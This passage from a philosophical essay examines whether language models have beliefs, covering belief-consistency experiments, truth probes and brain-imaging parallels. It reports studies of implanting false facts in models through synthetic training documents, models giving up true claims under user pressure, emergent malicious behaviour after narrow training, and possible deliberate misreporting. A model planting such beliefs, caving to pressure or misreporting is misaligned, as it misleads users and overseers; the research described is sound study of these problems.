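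She still seems reasonable. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so she should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. Her credences are coherent, unlike those of the students who misjudged Linda. Her beliefs contradict each other only if being 95% sure of something is enough for believing it.

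Some philosophers avoid the paradox by denying that the historian believes every claim in her book. But it would be odd to say that she doesn't believe what she wrote about the date of a battle just because the book is long. It is more plausible that a reasonable person can have beliefs that can't all be true.

### Everyday matters

People do meet a weaker condition, which requires only that some of their beliefs be stable. A woman who changes her mind about federal housing from one interview to the next still knows her own name, where she lives and which of her children is older. She will give the same answers to those questions next week, however they are worded, and she will act on them, as when she goes home after work. Duane Alwin, who studies the reliability of surveys, has found that people report facts about themselves much more consistently than they report their attitudes.

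The condition therefore makes most sense applied to one subject at a time. Someone whose answers about housing policy are random has no belief about housing policy, but this doesn't count against her belief about where she lives. If she were as erratic about her own address as Converse's interviewees were about foreign aid, and went to a different house each evening, we would have no reason to say she believed she lived in any of them. People also usually try to resolve a contradiction once they notice it, as Lewis did when he compared his beliefs about the street and the railway.

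## Do language models behave as if they had stable beliefs?

Language models, like people, may be steady on some subjects and erratic on others. Schwitzgebel therefore asks what it would take for a model to believe* one particular claim, that is, to behave as its believers do. Suppose the claim is that Paris is the capital of France. He sets five conditions:

- When someone asks for the capital, the model consistently answers Paris.
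- It often uses the fact when another question depends on it, such as which museums to visit in the French capital.
- It rarely denies the claim, says it doesn't know, or denies something that obviously follows.
- It draws the obvious conclusions. If it also believes* that the French parliament sits in the capital, it will usually say that the parliament sits in Paris.
- All this stays fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence against the claim.

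Schwitzgebel thinks models do very well on questions about Paris but less well on whether cobalt is two elements to the right of manganese in the periodic table. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element was in that position. It answered iron, explaining that the element would have atomic number 27, "which is iron". It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other tries it gave a single answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. ChatGPT 4.5 was just as inconsistent about whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of the time didn't generally meet his conditions for belief, although they probably did for widely known facts.

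Both models are old, so their mistakes are more useful as examples of failure than as evidence about current systems. The waffle failure is less serious, because someone with no view about breakfast might also answer differently from day to day, and we would conclude only that she had no view. In the manganese example, the model gave the correct order of the elements and contradicted it in the same reply. It had the information but didn't reliably use it, so it failed the fourth condition as well as the first.

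Schwitzgebel doesn't try to draw a sharp line between a model's beliefs* and its guesses. He thinks it is enough if attributing a belief* works well for the purpose at hand. That is sensible for everyday talk, but researchers who want to compare models need a measure of consistency and a way to handle claims that a model treats as likely but not certain.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Researchers commonly estimate a model's credence by asking it how confident it is, by putting the same question to it many times and counting the answers, or by looking up the probability it gives to the word "Yes". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise doubts about all three methods. Their example is the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

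The simplest way to test for a stable belief is to ask the model how confident it is. But the software picks each token partly at random, so a model that answers 75% might have answered 90% on another run. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief.

Counting answers averages out this randomness. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 attempts, the researchers infer a credence of about 0.95. But the count also depends on the temperature, a setting the user can change without changing anything the model has learned. A low temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, and a high one evens out the probabilities. Suppose the only possible answers are "Fincher" and "Tarantino", and the model gives Fincher a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1, or odds of 4 to 1. At temperature T, the odds become 4 to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, they are 16 to 1, and the researchers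 would infer a credence of about 0.94. At a temperature of 2, they are 2 to 1, and the researchers would infer about 0.67.

Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, and letting the software choose among all the tokens. They still see no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. In people, the two often differ. Someone who is 60% sure that Fincher directed the film will probably name him every time they are asked.

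The third method is difficult to apply because models assign probabilities to tokens, while credences concern propositions. "Yes", "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same proposition, so researchers would have to add up their probabilities. Some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". Researchers could leave those out and divide the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals. But if the affirmative words get 0.6, the negative words 0.1 and "Maybe" 0.3, the result is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, which looks confident even though the model would have answered "Maybe" three times in ten.

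Keeling and Street concluded that language models may well have credences, but that the evidence was inconclusive and the published measurements could be wrong even if models do have credences. Their objections are strongest against treating any one kind of answer as the credence itself. Researchers can instead ask many kinds of question and check whether a single credence would explain all the answers.

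### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tried this in September 2026 with nine models. They chose three subjects in which something is unknown but has a yes-or-no answer:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a profile from an American health survey
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to find out who is lying
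- whether people in one version of a social science experiment scored higher on average than people in the other.

Each subject had 500 cases, and the models answered 16 questions about every case. In the kidney disease cases, for example, three questions asked how likely the patient was to have the disease. The models answered one with a number, one on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing between five ranges. The other 13 questions asked for a decision. One asked whether to screen the patient. Four gave a threshold, such as screening anyone with at least a 20% chance of having the disease. Four offered a bet, such as gaining 4 points if the patient has it and losing 1 point otherwise. The last four specified how bad each kind of mistake was, for example that missing a sick patient is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one.

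The three examples above are the same decision in different words. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 0.2. The average loss is 4p from not screening and 1 − p from screening, so screening is better when p is above 0.2. A model should therefore answer yes to all three questions if its credence that the patient is ill is 0.3, and no to all three if it is 0.1.

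Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model has a single credence z for each case, and that each of its answers depends only on z and chance. For a decision, their equation amounts to

odds of "yes" = c × (z / (1 − z))ᵇ

where c and b are fixed for each question. Together they set the credence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and b sets how sharply it switches from one to the other. The table gives two invented examples in which the switch comes at a credence of 0.2.

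| Credence z | Chance of "yes" if b = 2 and c = 16 | Chance of "yes" if b = 6 and c = 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 16% | under 1% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 80% | 98% |

The researchers required b to be positive, so that a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, the test would be worthless, because the digits of one number could in principle encode any pattern of the 16 answers.

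They estimated b and c for each question from one set of cases and held back the rest for testing. For each held-back case, they estimated z from the model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also predicted the answers about likelihood from the decisions. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases that the model had answered differently and counted how often they had predicted the direction of the difference correctly. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Smolin and Wilder summarise the score for the most capable models as above 0.90, and their detailed results range from 0.8 to 0.95. Less capable models scored much lower.

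In a stricter test, the researchers used fixed rules to predict responses to types of question or subjects left out of the fitting. For example, they fitted the equation to thresholds and costs and then predicted bets, or fitted it to kidney disease and Werewolf and then predicted decisions about the experiments. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for the others.

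Weaker models also gave different answers to equivalent questions. They often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have something like a credence, but convert it into decisions differently depending on the wording. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best ones, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This partly answers Keeling and Street, because it gives a reason to think that a stated probability reflects something that also affects the model's decisions.

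A simple risk calculator could pass much of this test. If a program estimates a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, then compares it with a threshold, its decisions are perfectly predictable from the estimated risk. In a blog post, Wilder agrees that predictability alone isn't enough for belief, and he thinks the behaviour must also be what a roughly rational agent with those beliefs would do. The calculator arguably meets that standard too, but only for kidney disease. It is harder to deny that a system has beliefs when its bets, forecasts and votes in Werewolf all follow the same pattern.

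The experiment doesn't show that the models' beliefs last, because every question came with the full description of the case and a model could form a new judgement each time. The results therefore bear more on Schwitzgebel's conditions about using a claim and drawing conclusions from it than on his condition about stability. The experiment also covered only yes-or-no unknowns and single-step decisions. Smolin and Wilder didn't test people, so we don't know whether a person's 16 answers would be any more consistent with each other.

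### When the decision gives away more than the stated belief

A doctor might say that two patients each have a 30% chance of heart disease, yet send only one for treatment. If the patients she treats turn out to have the disease more often than untreated patients with the same estimate, she was evidently using information that her estimate left out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for this pattern in language models.

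The researchers used four medical tasks. Two used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used simulated cases of children with a fever or persistent crying. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it saw the same information and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with two amounts of reasoning.

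If a model's stated probability captures everything it is acting on, also knowing its decision shouldn't help predict who is ill. But the decision added information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though usually only a little. Including it reduced prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on their inferred credences and found that the decisions of the most capable models contained little extra information.

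Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama on fever. The results for the other six were inconclusive. This second test is necessary because a model that chose both its probabilities and its decisions at random would pass the first one, as its decisions would contain no information about anybody's health.

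A model can also act on its stated probabilities even if they break the rules of probability. Suppose it puts a patient's risk at 10% if he exercises and 30% if he doesn't, and treats the two as equally likely. Its estimate of his overall risk should then be the average, 20%. The models' answers usually departed from this rule by much more than a simple statistical program's, and the models that did well on decisions didn't necessarily do well on this test. People's credences are often incoherent in the same way.

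Neither test can rule out deliberate misreporting, because a sophisticated enough system could state false probabilities and choose its decisions to match. Yamin and colleagues therefore say that passing the tests is closer to failing to disprove a reported belief than to proving that the model holds it.

### Keeping a position under pressure

Experiments with single questions can't show whether a model sticks to a claim as a conversation goes on. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions on which every option counted as correct, so that a model's ability to find the answer wouldn't affect its consistency score. Further training on code and mathematics made models' beliefs more consistent as the text grew longer, although models with that training also made more logical errors. Making a model larger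 didn't by itself improve this consistency.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would give up five basic claims under sustained pressure from a user: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. The user never offered evidence against the particular claim being tested. A model failed if it endorsed the opposite claim or openly suspended judgement. Admitting uncertainty did not count as failing.

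All eight models available in October 2025 eventually failed, typically after three to eight turns. Sokol and colleagues then tested eight successors in February 2026. In a supplement to an earlier version of their paper, they reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had held firm on all five claims. In the October 2026 version, they reported that every model eventually gave way. Both results can be true because they had added further kinds of challenge for the models that withstood the first ones. The newer models were still harder to move than the older ones.

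The implications for belief are less clear. The study tested for *core* beliefs, which people are supposed to keep even when they can't answer an argument against them. A model could lack those and still have ordinary beliefs. The scoring was also strict, since a single failure in any of the five conversations about a claim counted against the model. Schwitzgebel requires only that a believer *rarely* deny what it believes, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how often the models failed. On Schwitzgebel's account, the dispositions that make up a belief also hold only if nothing interferes, and a long attempt to make a model deny that Madrid is the capital of Spain fairly clearly counts as interference.

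Still, the claim about Madrid closely resembles Schwitzgebel's example of Paris, and some of the 2025 models gave it up after a few turns. His fifth condition is that a belief* should be stable unless new evidence turns up, and there was no new evidence against this claim. The models could have kept the claim while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument, but none did. Sokol and colleagues expect that people would take this option more often, but they haven't tested people.

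The models may not have changed their minds. A person worn down by a stubborn acquaintance may say "Fine, the Earth is flat" without believing it. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model presented as hypothetical or as humouring the user, but they acknowledge that a model might have been humouring the user without saying so. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour fits this possibility. It declared evolution false, then retracted the statement under further pressure and said it had been trying to go along with the user's framework. The model also began every new conversation by rejecting the false claim again, so what happened in one conversation had no effect on the next. It therefore matters whether the belief is attributed to the model or to something that exists only within a conversation.

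### Who would the believer be?

When Anna tells ChatGPT her name, it can use the name for the rest of the conversation, while the same network is talking to another user named Omar. It would be strange to say that the network believes the user's name is Anna and also believes it is Omar. Philosophers have proposed several answers to the question of what, if anything, has the belief.

The network on its own, which only computes probabilities for the next token, is a poor candidate for having beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that "the very idea of belief is bound up with behaviour", and the network doesn't do anything until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks talk of belief becomes more natural as these systems grow more sophisticated.

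The hardware is a poor candidate for the believer too. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe how a company may process one message in a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles several conversations at once. If the believer were a single chip, it would leave a conversation halfway through and take part in several others.

Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. It begins with the first message and continues even if the company switches to another model partway through, because the new model receives the earlier text. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists who, according to Beckmann and Butlin, look for whatever has a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires that predicts its behaviour well, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Goldstein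 and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole behaves too differently in different contexts to qualify.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be a believer, and that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. The network runs once for every token, and he thinks only the transcript and the unchanged weights link one run to the next.

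Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch has overlooked much of what the network carries forward. As it processes each token, the network stores some of the results and uses them to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token draws on the previous 100 through 64,000 separate links, eight in each of 80 layers for every earlier token. Beckmann and Butlin compare these links to the psychological connections that hold a person's mind together over time. Birch could answer that the network can recompute all the stored results from the transcript, so they add nothing to the two links he already accepts. But each step still uses earlier processing as well as earlier words. Beckmann and Butlin think this favours identifying the entity with one model running in one conversation. If the company switches models, they would say that a new entity replaces the old one, while Chalmers would say that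 the old one continues.

Another candidate for the believer is the character that the model plays, which is usually a helpful assistant but can be someone else. When researchers trained models narrowly on insecure computer code, the models began to behave like a malicious character on unrelated subjects. Beckmann and Butlin think this and similar results show that characters have a lasting basis inside the network. They therefore take seriously two further views, that the believer is a character in one conversation or that it is a character the same model plays in many. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further in arguing that characters are real and arise between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other.

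Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case, such as whether a player called Jamie was a werewolf, without committing to a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each subject. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each piece and asked for a probability.

If the network had one fixed credence about Jamie, the model's answers shouldn't depend on which piece of reasoning it continued from. But the choice of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. Predictions of a model's decisions also tended to be more accurate when they used other answers that followed the same reasoning, though answers that followed different reasoning still helped.

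The result suggests that the network and the conversation each contribute something. Conversations with the same model start with much the same information about kidneys and werewolves, but they can reach different conclusions about Jamie. Reaching different conclusions doesn't by itself make them different believers. A person who thinks about Jamie on Monday and Friday may also reach different conclusions, and we don't count her as two people. But on Friday she can remember what she thought on Monday, whereas conversations that branch from the same starting point have no access to each other.

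The test compared answers across conversations, but the character a model plays may matter just as much for stability. GPT-5.2 kept its position on the Moon landings until Sokol and colleagues instructed it to be "friendly". It then withdrew the claim under pressure and offered 50% to represent suspended judgement. They took this as a sign that the model had no stable view of the world beneath its usual firmness. If the believer is the character, however, the experiment may have compared two believers, one more easily persuaded than the other. The problem with this defence is that anyone can make any system look consistent by counting a new believer whenever the answers change. It also doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply about manganese, in which the same character gave both iron and cobalt the atomic number 27.

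## Can a belief be found inside a language model, or inside a brain?

Gemini 3 Pro called evolution false and then retracted the statement, but we can't tell from what it wrote whether it ever changed its mind. Researchers can look at a model's internal activity instead, but they need to know what a belief would look like there. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for calling an inner state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

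Researchers look inside language models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief work better on people. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they really think, but a model can't spend money. On the other hand, researchers can alter a model's internal activity much more precisely than a person's.

### Four standards

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe that computes a number between 0 and 1 from a model's activity whenever the model processes a sentence. She wants to know whether the number shows how strongly the model believes the sentence.

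To meet the accuracy standard, the number must usually be high for true sentences and low for false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein require this, even though beliefs can be false, because they want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well, and false beliefs wouldn't explain that. They apply the standard only to settled questions that the model should be able to answer, much as someone interpreting a stranger's language would start with sentences about the weather rather than monetary policy.

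Coherence is about how the numbers for different sentences fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets a high number, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get about the same number, because they describe the same situation. If the two numbers were far apart, we couldn't say what the model believed about the cup. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

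Uniformity means that one way of reading the model's activity works across different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard mainly on practical grounds. A model that kept track of the truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use a probe to find out what it believed about a new subject, where they would most want to use one.

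The use standard requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same two philosophers (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), explains why accuracy isn't enough. If a man's uncle is always wrong about share prices, the man can make excellent forecasts by assuming the opposite of whatever his uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest on the basis of them. A probe's readings may likewise be accurate without being what the model believes.

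Testing whether a model uses an internal representation is harder for beliefs than for a game board. If researchers flip a disc in Othello-GPT's representation of the board, the rules of Othello determine which moves the model should now predict. No such rules determine what a model should output after researchers change one of its beliefs, because an honest model and a deceptive one could share the belief and produce opposite answers.

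Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree. People's beliefs aren't fully coherent, as the students who misjudged Linda showed, but they are coherent enough for us to predict and explain what people do. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats probe readings as estimates and departures from coherence as something to study. A strict cut-off would be hard to justify for people or machines. Without one, however, two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call a state a belief.

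### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on thousands of true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes did well even on a subject left out of their training. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with Meta's LLaMA 30B, then tried the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of the probes' accuracy across the three layers of the model that Levinstein and Herrmann examined.

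| Statements tested | Science | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negations, after training on plain statements only | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negations, after training that included negations on another subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half the negations were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Five of the six results in the middle row are below that. Adding negated statements to the training helped little, even though those probes had also been trained on the plain version of every test statement.

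A probe that was insensitive to the word "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way. If it classified 82% of plain statements correctly, it would classify only 18% of their negations correctly. The results for science fall between 18% and 82%, so the probes had apparently found something only partly sensitive to negation. For example, they may have responded to how well the words go together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do even in a sentence denying that the earth orbits the sun.

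Adding more negations to the training data wouldn't establish that a probe detects truth. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, and the true ones are nearly always also widely believed or easy to check online, so the probe could be detecting any of these properties.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels by training probes for coherence alone. Their probe gives a number p to a statement and q to its negation, and training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

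(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first part is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for giving 0.5 to every sentence. But a probe that gives 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it has a penalty of only 0² + 0.01² = 0.0001, even though its numbers don't depend on whether the sentences are true. Burns and colleagues had included a step to prevent this, but on Levinstein and Herrmann's sentences the probes still sorted sentences by whether they contained "not".

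### Better models and better probes

The failure was partly due to the models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Success only meant doing better than chance. The researchers also checked that the probes depended on what the model had learned. On one topic, the probes separated true from false statements perfectly with Llama 3.1 8B, but did little better than chance when the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones.

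The same model can also appear to pass or fail depending on which layer researchers examine. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated sentences. In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probe labeled almost all the true negated sentences false and almost all the false ones true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers of an older model, so this finding doesn't explain their result.

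Poulis and colleagues found that probes still failed on statements that take several steps to check, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. This limits uniformity, but it may be only weak evidence about belief. Most people have no opinion on whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 until they work it out. Similarly, a model may not yet have computed the answer in the layers where it has already recognised that Paris is in France.

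In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing a model's activity in the direction that the probe associated with truth or falsity reliably changed its behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied statements produced a direction that worked across subjects, so the models showed some uniformity too. The results were especially good for single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

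Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have belief-like attitudes according to some philosophical theories, such as a minimal functionalism. This is a reasonable reading of their results, and the 2023 negation failure is no longer a good argument that models contain nothing belief-like. But their uniformity result depended on training probes on varied statements, so it doesn't show that a probe trained only on statements about cities would reveal what a model believes about medicine.

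Another difficulty is that a probe trained on correct labels learns to predict those labels, which may differ from what the model believes. To show that a probe detects the model's beliefs, researchers need cases where the model is mistaken and the probe's output matches the mistake rather than the truth. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports such cases in models that had just given an answer. The models tended to represent answers they stood by as correct and answers they took back as incorrect, even when this didn't match the truth. Shifting their internal activity towards "incorrect" made them much more likely to take an answer back. Before doing so, they often produced further information to check it, such as a person's birthplace, roughly as people do when they begin to doubt what they have just said.

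### A cake baked at 450 °F

Researchers can also create cases of error. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The most absurd included the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Another claim was that cakes should bake at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of the usual 350 °F (177 °C).

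The researchers compared three methods:

- They put the claim in the prompt, choosing the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts that Claude had written.
- They edited the model's weights directly, to replace its link between cakes and 350 °F with one to 450 °F.
- They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as textbooks and news articles, which a language model had written as if the claim were true. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

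They then measured how deeply the model believed the claim. To test whether the belief generalized, they gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. To test the belief's robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or had another model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they used probes to test whether the model represented the claim internally in the same way as things it knew.

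Editing the weights worked badly throughout. Claims given in prompts generalized well, and ordinary truth probes classified most of them as true, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. After training on synthetic documents, the model used most of the claims in related tasks and kept them under pressure. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, the model's output included the common advice of 350 °F, but it still chose 450 °F. More time to reason made hardly any difference.

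The variety of the documents seems to explain much of the success. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks like the smart oven. A model can learn to repeat a sentence about cakes without changing anything else, but it has to connect the temperature with what else it has learned about baking to predict recipes, safety manuals and oven advertisements that all assume 450 °F.

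A prompt doesn't change the model's training, so the model can still fall back on 350 °F. It can also treat the prompt as something it has been told to say. Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tested this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. When an ordinary Qwen3-8B went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source, and words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in a readout of its internal activity. They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in the prompt for each document. Afterwards, the model usually treated *new* false claims in the prompt as its own knowledge, and the readout no longer showed that it registered them as false. When repeatedly challenged, though, it gave them up more readily than models trained on documents about those specific claims.

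Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model trained on documents was merely pretending. A model instructed to pretend that a claim was true answered direct questions well but, unlike the model trained on documents, did badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. When they trained a model on conversations that told it to pretend, it did not treat the claim as true once they removed the instruction. A notice at the top of each training document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened the training's effect only for absurd claims. Gilbert's students similarly remembered statements as true despite having seen the word "false", though they had been interrupted.

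The implanted claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law stayed brittle. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that asserted it. This is probably because the claim contradicts most of what the model had learned about astronomy. Under an inverse-cube law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter, and planets couldn't keep stable orbits. By contrast, few subjects outside baking depend on the temperature of an oven. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false version was a good predictor of how well training could implant it.

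A stricter probe test gave mixed results. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and looked for any pattern that separated false from true. They could pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five about earlier events. Picking out a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. For example, the probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which included words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

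Implanting a claim in a model also doesn't provide independent proof that the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether the training worked requires much the same tests as checking whether a model believes anything. The cake experiment does show that a false claim can become part of a model, affect tasks that don't mention it, and persist when challenged. Such a claim is a good candidate for a belief by Fodor's three requirements, but on Schwitzgebel's theory it is only a belief* unless the model is conscious.

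### Looking for beliefs in the brain

Researchers can't run most of these tests on people, but they can scan the brains of people who are judging statements. In 2008 Sam Harris, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen scanned 14 adults while they read statements on subjects from mathematics to religion and marked each one true, false or undecidable. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was more active when people accepted a statement than when they rejected it.

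A year later, Harris and colleagues compared 15 committed Christians with 15 nonbelievers. The two groups gave opposite answers to the religious statements, but in both groups the same region was more active for statements they accepted, whether these were about religion or ordinary facts. The signal therefore follows what a person accepts, whether or not it is true, and is somewhat uniform across people.

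In 2011 Pamela Douglas and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from such scans whether someone had accepted or rejected a statement. The best classifier was right 92% of the time. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar figure, 94%, for a truth probe on Llama 3 8B, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The scans are also much cruder than recordings of a model's activity, since the smallest unit in a typical brain scan covers hundreds of thousands of nerve cells.

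The brain classifiers face the same objection as the probes that failed on "not". Harris's participants accepted statements faster than they rejected them, and the region that was more active during acceptance also responds to rewards, so a classifier might be detecting that a judgement was easy or pleasant. It also doesn't identify *what* the person believes, which the experimenter has to get from the statement on the screen.

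In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories people were listening to, after recording each person for 16 hours. Their decoder could not determine whether the listener believed the story. Nobody has built a device that can scan a stranger and detect a particular belief, such as that her son is at school.

Standing beliefs are even harder to find, because they presumably lie in the connections between nerve cells, which a scan of brain activity won't show. Probes have the same limitation. They can read a model's activity while it processes a sentence about cakes, but between prompts, whatever the model believes about cakes is in its weights.

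Neuroscientists know most about stored states in mice. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues let mice explore a box and tagged the cells that were active in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The next day they put the mice in a different box and gave them mild shocks while using light to switch the tagged cells back on. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. The researchers had found part of a memory trace and used it to implant a false memory, much as others later implanted a false temperature in Llama.

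This is stronger evidence of use than any human scan provides, but a fear of a box is simpler than most human beliefs. The closest human evidence comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains as part of their treatment. In 2015 Matias Ison, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried showed these patients pictures of people at landmarks. Some cells that had responded only to the person began to respond to the landmark too, as soon as the patient had learned the pair. These cells may carry part of a belief, but the link between a person and a tower is the same whether the patient believes that the person visited the tower or that the person never did. The experiment didn't find anything that would distinguish the two beliefs.

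### Does anyone need to find the state?

These findings are a problem for a critic who won't credit a machine with a belief until someone has identified the inner state that carries it. Under the same rule, nobody would be entitled to say that a woman believes her son is at school, because nobody has identified that state in her brain. If the critic exempts people because they talk and act like believers, then inner states aren't required, and a machine could qualify in the same way.

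Herrmann and Levinstein avoid the dilemma because they don't claim that every believer must have an inner representation of truth. They point out that people explained each other's behaviour by beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain. We can see what people do, such as where they invest their savings. When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, they thought models' behaviour was too limited to show what models believe, so they recommended looking inside. Models now write and test software over many steps, which gives us more behaviour to go on and weakens this reason for relying on inner evidence.

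Representationalists can't give this answer, since they think a belief is an inner state. But they can say that such a state could exist without anyone having found it. Biologists had good evidence for genes from patterns of inheritance decades before they knew that genes were made of DNA. Psychologists have similar indirect evidence that people store the meaning of sentences. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs had people listen to a passage that included a sentence about a man sending a letter to Galileo. Less than half a minute later, they mostly missed changes to the wording of such a sentence but usually noticed changes to its meaning, such as Galileo sending the letter instead.

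In 1978 Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon found signs of how memory organises this content. After studying the sentence "The mausoleum that enshrined the tzar overlooked the square", people recognised "square" faster straight after "mausoleum" than straight after "tzar", although "tzar" is nearer to it in the sentence. That makes sense if they had stored the proposition that the mausoleum overlooked the square. Together with the work on cognitive dissonance, these results make it reasonable to think that people have stored states with content, even though nobody can locate the one about the mausoleum in the brain. A dispositionalist can accept this and still deny that the stored state is the belief.

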